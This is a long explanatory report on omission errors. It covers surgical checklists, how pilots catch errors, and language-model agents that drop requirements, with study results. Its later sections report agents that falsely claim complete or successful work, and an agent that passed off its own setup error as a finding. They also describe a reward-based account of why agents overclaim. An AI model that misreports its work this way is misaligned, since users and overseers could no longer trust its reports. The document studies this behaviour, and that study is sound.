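In 2013, Alex Arriaga and colleagues published a trial that measured omissions directly. Gawande, Arriaga and colleagues (2024), in *Development Validation and Implementation of Customized Checklists for Safe Surgery*, describe how 17 operating-room teams handled simulated emergencies, such as cardiac arrest, massive bleeding and a severe allergic reaction. Each team had crisis checklists for a randomly chosen half of the emergencies and worked from memory in the rest. Doctors watched the recordings and scored 47 key steps as done or not done.

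Teams missed 23 percent of the steps when they worked from memory and 6 percent when they had the checklists. Every team did better with the checklists. Each team worked under both conditions, so differences in skill between teams can't explain the result. The researchers also accounted for possible learning or fatigue over the day.

The trial has some weaknesses. Doctors watching a recording could probably see whether the team was reading from a list. Few real surgeons took part, and no real patient was at risk. Some participants started with a checklist and put it down mid-crisis, so the 6 percent applies to teams that had the lists available, whether or not they followed them throughout.

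These lists also differ from the WHO checklist in covering events that a clinician may see only a few times in a career. The team can read a step and then do it. The WHO checklist covers steps that people perform every day and could recite. People may omit a step in a crisis because they have hardly ever practised it, but they may omit a routine step because they have practised it so much that they no longer think about it. A list that prevents omissions in a crisis therefore may not prevent them in routine work.

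The project included one small test of a routine checklist, a version of the WHO checklist for operations that drain fluid from the brain. At two academic hospitals, staff carried out 71 percent of key steps before they adopted it and 82 percent afterwards. Most of the gain came from steps that prevent infection, and steps meant to prevent mechanical failure did not improve significantly. This was another before-and-after comparison, so it is weaker evidence than the crisis trial, but it suggests a smaller benefit for routine work.

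Other simulations have given mixed results. *Clinical use of an emergency manual by resuscitation teams* cites one on a surgical ward in which a written aid reduced omitted steps from 33 to 10 percent. But in *A Comparative Analysis of the Impact of Two Different Cognitive Aid Bundle Designs*, 27 anaesthesia teams still missed a median of 27 or 29 percent of critical steps, depending on which of two aids they used. That study didn't compare either aid with no aid, so the aids may have prevented many other omissions.

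*Impediments to and impact of checklists on performance of emergency interventions* describes a randomised trial that ran the simulation with primary-care staff in their own workplaces. The checklists made no significant difference. One reason may be that staff used the adrenaline injector incorrectly 76 percent of the time. A checklist can remind a nurse to give the injection, but she still needs practice to do it properly. Misusing the injector is a commission error, which a list of steps isn't designed to prevent.

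### More than a list in Michigan

The most famous medical checklist comes from intensive care. In 2006, Peter Pronovost and colleagues reported on a Michigan programme to prevent infections from central lines, catheters that deliver drugs into a large vein and can let bacteria in. The average rate fell from 7.7 infections per 1,000 days of catheter use to 1.4 after 16 to 18 months, as quoted in The Incidental Economist's *Why didn't checklists make surgery safer in Ontario?*

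The checklist covered a few simple practices, such as washing hands and cleaning the patient's skin with an effective antiseptic. But the hospitals also trained their staff, kept the necessary supplies together on a cart and told each unit its infection rate. Except in emergencies, staff could stop a doctor who skipped a step, which made the checklist close to a forcing function.

Pronovost later argued, with the sociologist Charles Bosk and others, that the checklist was one part of a programme that also had to change how people worked together. They rejected the popular story that a simple checklist had produced the result. A hospital that copied only the list would leave out most of what Michigan did. The infection rates can't show how much each part contributed, because the hospitals introduced all the parts together.

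### A completed form and a completed step

Ontario's reported 98 percent looks even less reliable beside observations from elsewhere. In *Suboptimal compliance with surgical safety checklists in Colorado*, Biffl, Gallagher and colleagues (2015) had trained staff watch 854 operations at ten hospitals that described the checklist as standard practice. Teams often failed to do everything the list required. In *Implementing a surgical checklist*, Levy, Senter and Hawkins (2012) also found poor adherence to individual items at a children's hospital, which they blamed on how the hospital had introduced the list.

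Recorded checklist use is generally higher than observed use, partly because the two measure different things. A nurse can truthfully record that the team held a time out even if nobody mentioned antibiotics. She can also tick every item at once from memory, like the power-plant operators who ticked several steps together, or tick an item just to complete the form.

Management pressure can quickly raise recorded checklist completion. *Interventions to Improve Compliance to Surgical Safety Checklist Use* describes how a hospital in Split, Croatia, tried to improve how staff filled in their checklists between April 2024 and May 2025. The director sent a letter saying the checklist was mandatory, department heads and head nurses had individual meetings, and managers then reviewed an audit of the forms. The average form went from 78.3 to 94.7 percent complete. Some of this improvement may reflect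 safer work, but a team could produce the same numbers by filling in the blanks after the operation, and telling the two apart would require an observer in the operating room.

The sign out was the least complete section of the Croatian forms before and after the campaign, at 70.2 and then 87.7 percent. Observers in other hospitals have also found it the weakest of the three pauses. It has the main features of a postcompletion step. The operation is over, some of the team may have left or started other work, and nothing about the patient prompts anyone to check the label on a specimen. The sign out is therefore easy to omit for the same reason as the steps it is meant to check.

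### Where the evidence stands in 2026

Recent reviews focus more on how teams use the checklist than on deaths. Habtie, Feleke and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond compliance*, combined 13 observational studies with 17,867 participants and put overall compliance with the WHO checklist, by then more than 15 years old, at 73 percent. An earlier review, *Effect of the surgical safety checklist on provider and patient outcomes* (2022), noted that little research describes how teams go through the list, as opposed to whether they complete it.

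*Postoperative Adverse Events Inconsistently Improved by the World Health Organization Surgical Safety Checklist* still gives a useful overall count of patient outcomes, covering 25 studies. Complications fell significantly in 10 of the 20 studies that reported them and rose in one. Deaths fell significantly in 4 of 18 and rose in one. If checklists had no effect and the studies were unbiased, only about one study in 40 would show a significant fall by chance, far fewer than did. But many hospitals were improving anyway, and Urbach and colleagues warn that hospitals that improved are more likely to publish.

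Researchers still use weak study designs. *Implementation of a Structured Perioperative Checklist-Based Standardization Process and Early Postoperative Outcomes*, published in October 2026, compares patients who had weight-loss surgery at one Turkish hospital before and after it introduced a checklist. The "before" period lasted two months and the "after" period 17. The same surgical team treated both groups and was presumably gaining experience throughout. Such a study can add little to what Haynes and colleagues found in 2009, whatever its results.

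Phelan, Agbeko and colleagues (2026), in *Interventions to reduce postoperative mortality in low-and middle-income countries*, examined trials of various ways to prevent deaths after surgery, not only checklists. Staff adherence to the new procedures was generally above 90 percent, but only 4 of the 18 trials found a significant fall in deaths. Carrying out a step reliably helps patients only if the step itself is effective enough.

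The strongest evidence that checklists reduce omitted steps comes from simulated emergencies, where they cut missed steps by about three quarters in a randomised trial. In real operations, teams using the WHO checklist also omitted fewer of the steps researchers counted, but the improvement was smaller in Norway and uneven across the eight hospitals. The evidence that patients benefit is strongest for complications, which fell in the Norwegian trial, and much weaker for deaths. No study has established that patients did better because teams omitted fewer steps, and the results from Hospital 1 and the Norwegian infection figures suggest that other changes mattered too. A fair trial of a checklist for agents would have to compare the finished work with the user's original request, with and without the list. It would also have to count missing requirements separately from ticked items and overall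 quality.

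## How omissions are noticed before work is declared complete

Someone who checks finished work against the original request is looking for what is missing. Suppose the coding agent in the invoice example adds a download button to the website, but the button produces a blank page. The shop owner will find out the first time she clicks it. If the agent forgets to add the button to the mobile app, the app will look just as it did before, and she will notice only if she thinks to look for the button.

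According to Alexander, people also miss their own omissions because they tend to check the result of an action soon after taking it, and a forgotten action leaves no result to check and no particular moment at which to check it. In a diary study she describes, people discovered forgotten actions when something reminded them, when they went back over events in their minds, or when they saw that a goal was still unmet. People therefore need a cue or a list of what should be there to notice an omission, much as they do to remember the step in the first place.

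### Who caught the pilots' errors

Alexander tested these ideas on reports that airline crews had sent to the Aviation Safety Reporting System between 1988 and 1996. She reviewed 1,091 reports and kept 245, mainly those that described an unintended error by the crew and explained how someone had noticed it. They described 107 omissions and 138 commission errors. She could tell who had noticed the error in about 220 cases.

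| Who noticed the error | Omissions | Commission errors |
|---|---|---|
| The pilot who made it | 24% | 18% |
| Another member of the crew | 18% | 23% |
| Air traffic control | 52% | 57% |
| Other ground staff | 6% | 2% |

The two columns don't differ significantly. Both give shares of the errors that someone caught, so they don't measure how likely anyone is to catch an omission. Measuring that would require counting the errors nobody noticed, which no pilot could have reported. The controllers' share is large partly because reporting gives pilots immunity, which matters most when a controller has already seen the error.

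The reports are more informative about how crews noticed their errors. Crews themselves caught 38 omissions that Alexander could classify. They noticed half of these during a routine check of the aircraft's settings, compared with 29 percent of 52 commission errors. They noticed a third of the commission errors, but only 16 percent of the omissions, through a result of the error other than the aircraft's behaviour. For example, one pilot changed the frequency of the wrong radio channel, and the crew noticed when the channel they were using went quiet. These differences are in the direction Alexander's argument predicts, but the overall pattern could be due to chance.

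Two older studies that she describes come closer to real detection rates, because researchers counted the errors themselves. In a hospital study by Barker (1962), observers recorded 93 medication errors by nine nurses, 37 percent of which were omitted doses. The nurses noticed none of the 93, so the study can't show that omissions are harder to notice than other errors.

The other study, by Allwood (1984), does suggest a difference. Sixteen people solved two statistics problems while thinking aloud. They caught 87 percent of their errors in carrying out a method and 52 percent in choosing one. Alexander's summary implies that just over half of the remaining errors were skipped steps, and that people caught only about a quarter of all the remaining errors. The study is a small basis for a general claim, but Allwood also concluded that people have difficulty detecting their own omissions.

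### Why a second person often misses the same step

Airlines rely on a second pilot to catch errors the first one misses. *Enhancing Flight-crew Monitoring Skills Can Increase Flight Safety* (Sumwalt, Thomas and Dismukes, 2002) cites audits of more than 2,000 airline flights, in which crews failed to notice 64 percent of their unintentional errors. If two pilots each missed half of the errors independently, together they would miss only a quarter. Either each pilot misses far more than half, or the two tend to miss the same errors.

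Sumwalt and colleagues also cite an NTSB study of 37 accidents caused by crews, 84 percent of which involved inadequate monitoring or a failure to challenge the other pilot. Accident records would show poor monitoring even if pilots usually monitored well, because errors that the second pilot catches seldom end in accidents.

The second pilot is often busy. In a study of 200 incident reports, 89 percent of monitoring errors happened while a pilot was also doing something else, such as programming the flight computer. Sumwalt and colleagues think airlines encouraged this by treating monitoring as a secondary duty. A captain notices at once if the first officer hasn't loaded the takeoff data, but may not notice that the first officer was watching the taxi route instead of loading it. Serious errors are also rare, so a pilot who watches carefully will usually find nothing and may become bored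 or complacent.

A second person who shares the first one's expectations can check carefully and still miss an error. Alexander points out that pilots who have misunderstood a controller's instruction can't discover the mistake by comparing their actions with what they think the controller said. The controller can catch it because he knows what he asked for and can see on his screen what the aircraft is doing. The other pilot may also notice if she heard the instruction correctly, but if she misheard it too, her check doesn't help.

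People may also check less carefully when they know that someone else is checking. Suppose, for illustration, that one careful person catches 80 percent of omissions, so two working independently would catch 96 percent. If each relies on the other and catches only 55 percent, together they catch just under 80 percent, no better than one careful person. The prescribing experiment described earlier found a similar effect when people relied on a computer that failed to alert them.

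Finally, the second person may check an answer rather than the work. When the first officer of Delta Flight 1141 answered the flaps item from habit, anyone who only listened would have heard the correct response. Similarly, the nurses in Barker's study updated patients' records from medication cards, and no later step compared the cards with the doctors' original orders. If a card was wrong, a nurse could check her work against it and still repeat the mistake.

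A second person may catch more errors if the aircraft clearly displays the relevant setting. The other crew member caught 26 errors in 121 reports from highly automated aircraft, compared with 7 in 124 reports from conventional ones. Alexander had expected the opposite, because each pilot on an automated aircraft can enter settings without the other seeing. Extra displays of the target altitude may explain the difference, or pilots on automated aircraft may have caught each other's errors later, after the errors had become serious enough to report.

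To improve monitoring, US Airways changed the title "pilot not flying" to "pilot monitoring", required at least one pilot to watch the aircraft at all times, and had instructors introduce subtle faults in simulator training. Trainees usually missed the faults at first but understood by about the third session why monitoring mattered. When Sumwalt and colleagues described the programme, the airline was still looking for a way to measure whether monitoring had improved.

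### Finding what is missing from a text

Language models in 2025 had trouble with a very simple version of this problem. In *AbsenceBench*, Fu, Shrivastava and colleagues (2025) gave 14 models an original document and a copy with about a tenth of its lines removed, then asked which lines were missing. The 4,302 documents were poems, sequences of numbers and proposed changes to software. The two versions together averaged only 5,000 tokens, and an ordinary file-comparison program could easily have found the missing lines.

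Fu and colleagues scored the answers with F1, the measure used in *PM-Bench*, so a model lost points both for missing a removed line and for listing one that was still there. These are the scores of five of the models, as percentages:

| Model | Poems | Numbers | Software changes | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, with reasoning | 87.3 | 95.4 | 30.9 | 71.2 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, with reasoning | 72.7 | 96.0 | 40.0 | 69.6 |
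| GPT-4.1 | 54.3 | 57.5 | 36.2 | 49.3 |
| GPT-4o | 38.4 | 48.1 | 39.4 | 42.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 4.9 | 21.9 | 17.3 | 14.7 |

The same kind of model is very good at finding text that doesn't belong. When Fu and colleagues inserted lines from Harry Potter instead of removing lines, the three models they tested scored about 99.5 percent on poems and at least 86 percent on software changes. The models scored an average of 57 points lower when they had to identify removed lines.

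Fu and colleagues suggest that models miss omissions because of how attention works. A model can attend to a strange line, but a gap gives it nothing to attend to. They tested this by putting a marker such as "missing line" wherever they had removed something, and scores rose by 35.7 percent on average. The result fits their explanation, but the marker also makes the task much easier for any reader by showing exactly where to look, so the result doesn't establish what happens inside the model.

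Models also scored lower when fewer lines were missing, which would be a problem for anyone checking nearly complete work. The scoring may explain part of this. If a model finds all 50 missing lines but also lists five lines that are still there, its F1 score is 95 percent. If only five lines were missing and it again finds them all but wrongly lists five others, its score is 67 percent, even though it made the same number of mistakes.

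Reasoning before answering helped a little, raising Gemini's average from 63.6 to 71.2 percent and Claude's from 66.9 to 69.6. Explaining the task before showing the documents also helped. In a version of the test with more varied gaps, Claude's score on poems fell from 78.8 to 66.1 percent when the instructions came after the documents, though its scores on the other two kinds of document hardly changed.

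All of these models were well behind the leading ones by late 2026, so their scores are a poor guide to how often a current model would miss a gap. The contrast between removed and inserted lines is more useful because it suggests that looking for each required item would work better than asking "Is anything missing?" For example, a model asked "Where is the download button in the mobile app?" has something specific to look for, and failing to find it reveals the omission. A list of requirements would then work like Fu and colleagues' markers, by giving the checker something to attend to for each possible gap. However, AbsenceBench didn't test questions of this kind, and matching a requirement with finished work is harder than matching a line of a poem with its copy.

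### Agents that submit without checking

An agent can do a final check only if it stops to do one. *OSWORLD 2.0* (XLANG Lab and collaborators, June 2026) tested agents on 108 long computer tasks, such as claiming travel expenses or editing a video. The median task takes a person about 1.6 hours. The paper scored the final result of each task against an average of 27 checkpoints. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.8, earned 54.8 percent of the available credit but fully completed only 20.6 percent of the tasks.

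The researchers read the agents' runs and found that agents often submitted work without checking properties the task depended on. In the expenses task, an agent read the rules on account codes and compared the claim with bank charges before submitting it, but the form could still have wrong fields, missing details or incomplete supporting documents. In another task, some of the weaker runs submitted an incomplete application for a visa document, although the agent could have asked the user for the missing financial evidence.

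Agents also sometimes noticed a problem and submitted anyway. In one task involving purchase orders, new messages changed the rules while the agent was working. Once an agent had made an early decision, it often didn't fully correct its work in response to later evidence. This seems different from the pilots' difficulty, because the information had reached the agent but didn't change the result.

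Agents spent about 10 percent of their activity on verification. No model spent as much as 7 percent on recovering from errors and repairing them, even though the agents failed most of the tasks. It is unclear how many failures a final check would have prevented, because the researchers gave examples of skipped verification but did not count how often it caused a failure. Some of the failures were commission errors. In the purchase-order task, for instance, Claude Opus 4.7 overlooked an approval, but GPT-5.5 made a commission error by overwriting a protected row in the spreadsheet.

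Newer models do better on this test. OpenAI reports scores of 72.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra and 65.7 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. If these are partial scores, they should be compared with the earlier 54.8 percent, not with the 20.6 percent of tasks fully completed.

GPT-6 Astra still made an error much like those in *OSWORLD 2.0* when the research group Epoch AI gave it some of the group's own work. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, describe a pilot experiment in which Astra set too low a limit on how much text the models it was testing could produce, so 22 percent of the runs returned no answer. Astra noticed the missing answers but reported them as an important finding about the models' abilities. A final check for missing answers would have helped only if the checker also questioned Astra's explanation. Newer models still need someone to check their work. Hong (2026),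 in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tested six models on Epoch's tasks, and none met the standard Epoch expects of its employees.

### Three ways to check before finishing

An agent can review its own work, a separate model can review it, or either can check the work against the original request one requirement at a time. These checks help catch omissions that have different causes.

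An agent that reviews its own work still has its earlier reasoning in context, including any statement that a requirement is finished. It may accept that statement much as a pilot trusts a memory of having set the flaps.

Models may also be too generous when judging their own work. According to Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026), Jinming Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that greater capability did not reduce models' bias towards their own output and could make it worse. This bias is different from failing to notice an omission, though. A model might prefer its own report to a better one and still notice, if asked, that its report has no section on costs.

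A separate model can check the work without starting from the first agent's reasoning. Ideally, like the controller, it would have the user's original words and the finished work but not the agent's account of what it did. If it has only the agent's summary of the request, it is more like the nurse with the medication card and can't find a requirement that the summary left out. It may also misread the request in the same way as the first agent, especially if the two models have similar training.

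Checking item by item helps with a different problem, the difficulty of thinking of each requirement unaided. The closest evidence from agents is the *Omni-Workspace* experiment described earlier, in which a running list of requirements, together with notes on the files, reduced omissions by 30 percent. But the agent had that list throughout the job, so the experiment didn't isolate the effect of a final check. Like checks that block submission, a list the agent writes itself may also leave out a requirement.

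Researchers could compare the three checks directly by deleting one required item from some finished jobs and then running each check on every job, including the complete ones. They should test the item-by-item check with both the agent's list and one that a person draws up from the request. They would also have to count how often each check reported an omission in complete work.

### What a shared blind spot costs

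Suppose a request has 12 requirements, and the agent has a 2 percent chance of omitting each one. If the omissions are independent, the chance that it meets all 12 is 0.98¹², or 78 percent. If a check catches 80 percent of omissions and the agent repairs everything the check finds, each requirement has a 0.4 percent chance of staying missing, and the agent delivers complete work 95 percent of the time.

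But suppose the checker can't detect half of the omissions because it misread the request in the same way as the agent. It still catches 80 percent of the other half, so it catches 40 percent overall. Each requirement now has a 1.2 percent chance of staying missing, and 87 percent of jobs are complete.

| Check | Chance that a given requirement stays missing | Jobs with all 12 requirements met |
|---|---|---|
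| None | 2% | 78% |
| One check that catches 80% of omissions | 0.4% | 95% |
| The same check, unable to see half of the omissions | 1.2% | 87% |
| Two such checks with the same blind spot | 1.04% | 88% |
| Any number of such checks | At least 1% | At most 89% |

Repeating a check that shares the agent's misreading of the request is almost useless. A hundred such checks would do worse than one by someone who had read the request correctly. This is a reason to have the checker interpret the request independently instead of asking the same model again whether it is sure.

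All of these inputs, including the 2 percent, the 80 percent and the half, are illustrative. Real omissions, like skipped lines on a checklist, are also unlikely to be independent, because an agent that overlooks one paragraph may miss three requirements at once.

False alarms also matter more when the checker goes item by item, because each item is another chance to raise one. If the checker wrongly reports 5 percent of finished requirements as missing, it will raise at least one false alarm in 46 percent of jobs where nothing is missing. Over 100 jobs, it would catch about 19 of the 24 omissions and raise about 59 false alarms. An agent that responds to a false alarm by looking again loses only a little time, but one that adds a second download button makes the work worse. A user who receives three false alarms for every real omission may stop reading the checker's reports.

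### Closing an item with evidence

The checker can reduce both kinds of error by asking for evidence. A tick beside "test invoices deleted", like the power-plant operators' ticks, records only what the agent believes. Evidence is something that would look different if the agent had left the step out. For the invoices, it could be a database search that finds none, provided the same search found them earlier. Otherwise the agent might simply have searched in the wrong place.

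The evidence also has to come from the finished work. If an agent tests the download button and then changes the code behind it, the earlier test is out of date. The same is true if the user changes the request. In the purchase-order task, an agent could have had good evidence that it had followed the budget rule, and a message a minute later could have made that evidence irrelevant. A harness could reopen an item whenever the agent changes the files that item depends on or the user sends a new instruction.

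Evidence can expose even a misreading that the agent and the checker share, because it shows someone else how the agent interpreted the request. Suppose the shop owner wants the agent to update the help page for customers, but the agent updates one for her staff. If the agent only ticks "help page updated", a checker that misread the request in the same way will approve it, and the owner will see nothing wrong. She can see that the agent changed the wrong page if it has to give the page's address and quote the new instructions.

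She still has to look at the evidence, and she may misread it. Astra had evidence of its own mistake, the fact that 22 percent of the runs had returned nothing, but drew the wrong conclusion from it. The figure still allowed the staff at Epoch to find the mistake, which they couldn't have done from a tick beside "experiment completed".

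## Where the comparison between people and agents fails

Psychologists and engineers designed most of the remedies above for skilled people who understand a familiar step, intend to do it, and briefly lose track of it. An agent can drop a requirement when none of this is true. The instruction may still be in its context word for word, but the agent may have misread it from the start, or may report the work as finished because such reports scored well in training. A reminder that helps a pilot who forgot the flaps may have no effect in these cases.

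### Instructions that don't fade

In Altmann and Trafton's theory, a goal weakens with age and newer goals interfere with it. An instruction in an agent's context stays unchanged until the harness compacts the history, which may remove it all at once. Until then, every earlier version of the instruction remains too, so if a shop owner asks for blue buttons, then green and finally grey, the context contains all three colours.

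Proactive interference is the psychological term for older memories disrupting the recall of newer ones. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, adapted a classic test of it for language models. Each model read a stream of entries such as "tools: plunger" and "tools: hammer". Each of the 46 categories had between 3 and 400 successive values, and the model had to give the latest value for each category. Accuracy fell by a roughly constant amount each time the number of values doubled, and for many models it approached zero. At low and moderate loads, most wrong answers were earlier values from the same category. In the human studies Wang and Sun cite, recall of the latest item worsens at first but then levels off.

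Telling people to forget outdated items helps them, but when Wang and Sun inserted an instruction for language models to forget all previous values of a category, accuracy with 100 values rose by less than 10 percentage points, and errors clustered on the values just before the instruction. It worked better to insert a fake exchange in which the user asked for the current values, the assistant gave them, and the user announced a new batch. Gemini 2.0 Flash then did as well with 150 values per category as it normally did with 30 to 45.

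Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, gave 39 models a series of values for each category and asked for either the first or the latest. Every model did better on the first, whereas people in comparable experiments usually have more trouble with the older item. With 300 values per category, the models' average accuracy was about 25 percent for the first value and 3 percent for the latest. On a scale where perfect recall of the latest values would score about 188, Claude 4.5 Opus scored 170, GPT-5 99 and o1 22. A model would score 22 if it answered perfectly with three values per category and got everything wrong with ten or more. But o1 recalled first values perfectly with 300, so its sudden drop in accuracy on the latest values may have a cause other than poor memory, such as how it interpreted the question.

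Newer models can handle the simple version. In *When Context Changes* (Guo, Fang and colleagues, 2026), GPT-5 and Gemini gave the current value in all 36 tests with 256 outdated values, while GPT-4o gave an old value in 32 of them. Leading models still often fail on harder cases. Guo and colleagues wrote logs of 2,048 operations that moved items among 16 slots, then asked what was in a slot at the end. GPT-5.6 Sol answered 9 of 40 questions correctly and Claude Opus 4.8 answered 18, although nine of Opus's failures were responses that hit the length limit. Both models answered all 40 correctly when they saw only the final state. These logs test more than interference, because the model also has to follow a long chain of moves, and one mistake can make the answer wrong.

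Guo and colleagues found that when two small open models gave an old value, the current one was still available in their internal state. On these errors, a simple classifier trained to read the current value from that state gave it an average probability of 85 percent in Qwen and 82 percent in Llama. Their explanation is that several old values can together attract more attention than the current one. If the current value gets three times as much weight as each old value, its share of the total falls from 75 percent with one old value to 25 percent with nine.

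Rehearsing an intention strengthens it in a person, but reminding an agent of an outdated requirement can do harm, even if the reminder labels it as outdated. When Guo and colleagues moved such a mention closer to the question, Qwen's rate of outdated answers rose from 14.8 to 36.7 percent, though GPT-4o gave none in either position. A harness should therefore replace an outdated requirement in the agent's list instead of adding the new version below it. A person or model must still work out the current version, and a model that does so from a long history can be misled by the outdated mentions in it.

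A model can stop following an instruction even when the instruction never changes. Zhu and Yuan (2026), in *When LLMs Forget What They Believe*, had a user set a standing rule, such as answering in exactly three bullet points, and then continue the conversation. At the test point they made two copies of the conversation. The user asked the next question in one and asked the model to restate the rule in the other. In 88.6 percent of failures, the model could state the rule it had broken. Gemini 3.1 Pro produced well over half of the failures, but the share was still 84.4 percent without it. *TriggerBench* found a similar gap, but there the user often hadn't asked for anything. A larger memory would not help much with these failures, because the model could already recall the rule.

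### Requests an agent never fully understood

A pilot who forgets the flaps has set them thousands of times before and knows exactly what "flaps" means. An agent has to work out the requirements of each new request from someone else's wording, so it has many more opportunities to misread them.

Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026), in *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, studied how agents fail as tasks get longer. They lengthened tasks that an agent could do, either by adding intermediate steps or by joining several tasks together. GPT-5-mini and Claude 4 Sonnet worked on websites, databases, an operating system's command line and a simulated robot. Of 3,132 runs, 1,995 failed, and a language model assigned the failures to seven categories. One category, "Instruction", includes failures in which the agent only partly understood the request, getting the main action right but missing an exception or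 a qualifier. For example, an agent told to put a block in the "mismatching" bowl puts it in the bowl of the same colour.

Instruction errors, or misreadings, made up 25.9 percent of failures on the command line, second to planning errors at 36.7 percent. Limited memory caused another 15.1 percent, as when earlier information dropped out of the context. Ignoring constraints that were still in the context accounted for less than 5 percent, a remainder that also included false assumptions. Based on the published shares, misreadings caused at most about 8 percent of failures on websites and 5 percent with the robot.

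Even the 25.9 percent figure is only a rough measure of dropped requirements. The category also includes ambiguous or impossible requests, so the agent wasn't always at fault. The breakdown by model doesn't match the total either. Claude's share on the command line was 23.4 percent and GPT's was at most 17.7 percent, so their average can't reach 25.9 percent. The charts also name older models than the text does. Some dropped requirements are counted in other categories. For example, the judge recorded a planning error when an agent asked to report enrolment, charter schools, test results and several other statistics for a county's high schools only counted the high-poverty schools.

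*PersonaCUABench* found few cases in which an agent never engaged with a stated requirement. But an agent that partly understands a requirement still engages with it, so the two studies are compatible.

A checklist won't help if the agent copies its misreading into the list. Aviation has a better model, because pilots read a clearance back to the controller, who can correct them before they act on it. An agent could similarly describe the finished work to the user before starting, but it would have to do more than repeat the user's words. If it took "mismatching bowl" to mean the bowl of the same color, the user couldn't detect the error from "I will put the block in the mismatching bowl", but could from "I will put the red block in the red bowl".

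### When claiming success pays

Agents also claim to have finished work when their action logs show that they haven't. In *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues, 2026), twelve models reviewed sets of files, for example to find security problems in a billing service. All the files fitted in each model's context, and the prompt asked the agent to report how it had scoped the review. In 67.9 percent of 1,140 runs, the agent missed at least one file completely, even though reading a single distinctive line counted as covering a file. In 52.8 percent of those incomplete reviews, the agent claimed to have covered everything, in 27.5 percent it didn't disclose the gap, and in 19.6 percent it admitted the gap.

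Agents that falsely claimed a complete review missed planted defects about 1.8 times as often as agents that had covered every file. Models also misled users in different ways. Claude Opus 5 made an explicit false claim in 59 percent of its incomplete reviews and disclosed the gaps in the rest, while Grok-4.6 mostly left gaps unmentioned.

Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* suggests a possible cause. Some training may reward apparent success, and models may carry the resulting behaviour into real work. Suppose a grader gives one point for work that looks complete, and nothing for work the agent reports as unfinished or for a false claim of success that the grader detects. If the grader detects 70 percent of false claims, claiming success on unfinished work scores 0.3 points on average, while reporting the gap scores none. Training would then favour the false claim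 even though the grader usually detects it. The incentive would reverse if reporting the gap scored more than 0.3 points, or if a detected false claim lost more than about 0.43.

The evidence for this cause is still indirect. Smyth and colleagues cite work by Højmark and colleagues suggesting that reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from scores on its attempts, can make models more sensitive to what graders appear to reward, sometimes at the expense of honesty. But Smyth and colleagues did not vary how their models were trained, so they can't say whether rewards caused the false claims. A direct test would train two copies of a model on the same tasks and compare how often each overclaimed. One copy's grader would see only the final report, while the other's would also see the record of the agent's actions.

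An early finish can also be an honest misjudgement. In *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026), agents ended 124 runs before their time ran out, and 14 of these had earned at least three quarters of the credit. The tests they hadn't passed were hidden, so the agents may have had no sign that anything was missing. *Done, But Not Sure* (2026) describes agents in simulated environments that reported success without having made any progress. Their behaviour doesn't show whether they misjudged the situation or used the report as a default way to end the run. Some models make the opposite error. InternVL3.5-38B reached the goal in 399 runs but failed to report it in 201 of them, which would be unexpected if it had simply learned to claim success.

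If training is the cause, the closest human parallel is a violation. A nurse who skips some checks but ticks every box so she can go home on time hasn't forgotten the checks, and reminding her won't help. Nobody has shown that agents deliberately break rules in the same sense, but a longer checklist may likewise only give an agent more boxes to tick falsely. It would be better to give credit for admitting gaps and to have the harness, which already records the agent's actions, list the files the agent opened.

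The agent's closing message can also mislead whoever reviews the work. According to *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026), agents designed to announce completion falsely claimed success in 75.8 percent of their failures on AppWorld, a set of tasks with personal apps. Language models judging the work often missed these failures because they treated confident closing language as evidence that the work was done.

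### Do prohibitions wear off?

Checklists mostly remind people to do things. Users also tell agents what not to do, and there is no single moment when an agent can tick off a prohibition. Gamage (2026), in *Omission Constraints Decay While Commission Constraints Persist in Long-Context LLM Agents*, argues that agents become less likely to obey prohibitions as a conversation grows but continue to meet requirements. In the title, an "omission constraint" is a prohibition, so breaking one is an error of commission. A "commission constraint" is a requirement, so failing to meet one is an error of omission.

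Gamage had models help debug a web application. At the second turn, the models read a policy containing three requirements and five prohibitions. At a later turn, they had to write a detailed incident report. The table shows the percentage of 30 runs in which Mistral Large 3 followed each rule in that report.

| Rule | Turn 5 | Turn 10 | Turn 13 | Turn 16 | Turn 20 | Turn 25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
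| No bullet points | 73 | 53 | 37 | 33 | 27 | 20 |
| No code blocks | 100 | 93 | 73 | 77 | 80 | 53 |
| No headings | 100 | 100 | 100 | 93 | 97 | 87 |
| No first person | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 97 |
| No use of "however" | 100 | 90 | 97 | 97 | 93 | 100 |
| Include the incident number | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 | 100 |

Gamage's main figure, a fall from 73 to 33 percent, is therefore the result for one rule in one model. That model's compliance with the ban on code blocks also fell, but it mostly kept following the other three bans. Gamage also published results by rule for three more models. Qwen 3.5's compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 60 to 10 percent, Nemotron's fluctuated between 43 and 77 percent, and Gemma 4 never broke the rule in this version of the test. All three models followed each of the other bans at least 90 percent of the time.

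Models didn't always follow requirements either. Qwen was supposed to end every response with a certain tag, but it did so in only 23 to 47 percent of runs, whatever the length of the conversation. Mittal also found that models tended to drop rules about endings and that bans were mostly easy to follow, so the two studies conflict mainly over bullet points.

Conversation length explains part of that conflict. Mittal's models answered a single request, while Gamage's had to follow the rules through many turns. To separate the effect of the number of turns from that of the amount of text, Gamage added descriptions of 20 unneeded tools, about 10,000 tokens in total. At turn 5, compliance with the bullet-point rule fell from 73 to 50 percent in Mistral, from 77 to 43 in Nemotron and from 60 to 10 in Qwen. Across all runs, the amount of text predicted failures and the number of turns did not.

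But length can't be the whole explanation. Three of the four models broke the bullet-point rule in at least 23 percent of runs at turn 5, before the conversation had grown long. Gamage also gave two other models text of similar length about monitoring equipment instead of cloud tools. That text did much less harm to one and no measurable harm to the other, so the content of the added text mattered too. In Zhu and Yuan's tests, seven models followed both the rule and the current request 90.9 percent of the time at turn 3 and still did so 90.0 percent of the time at turn 12.

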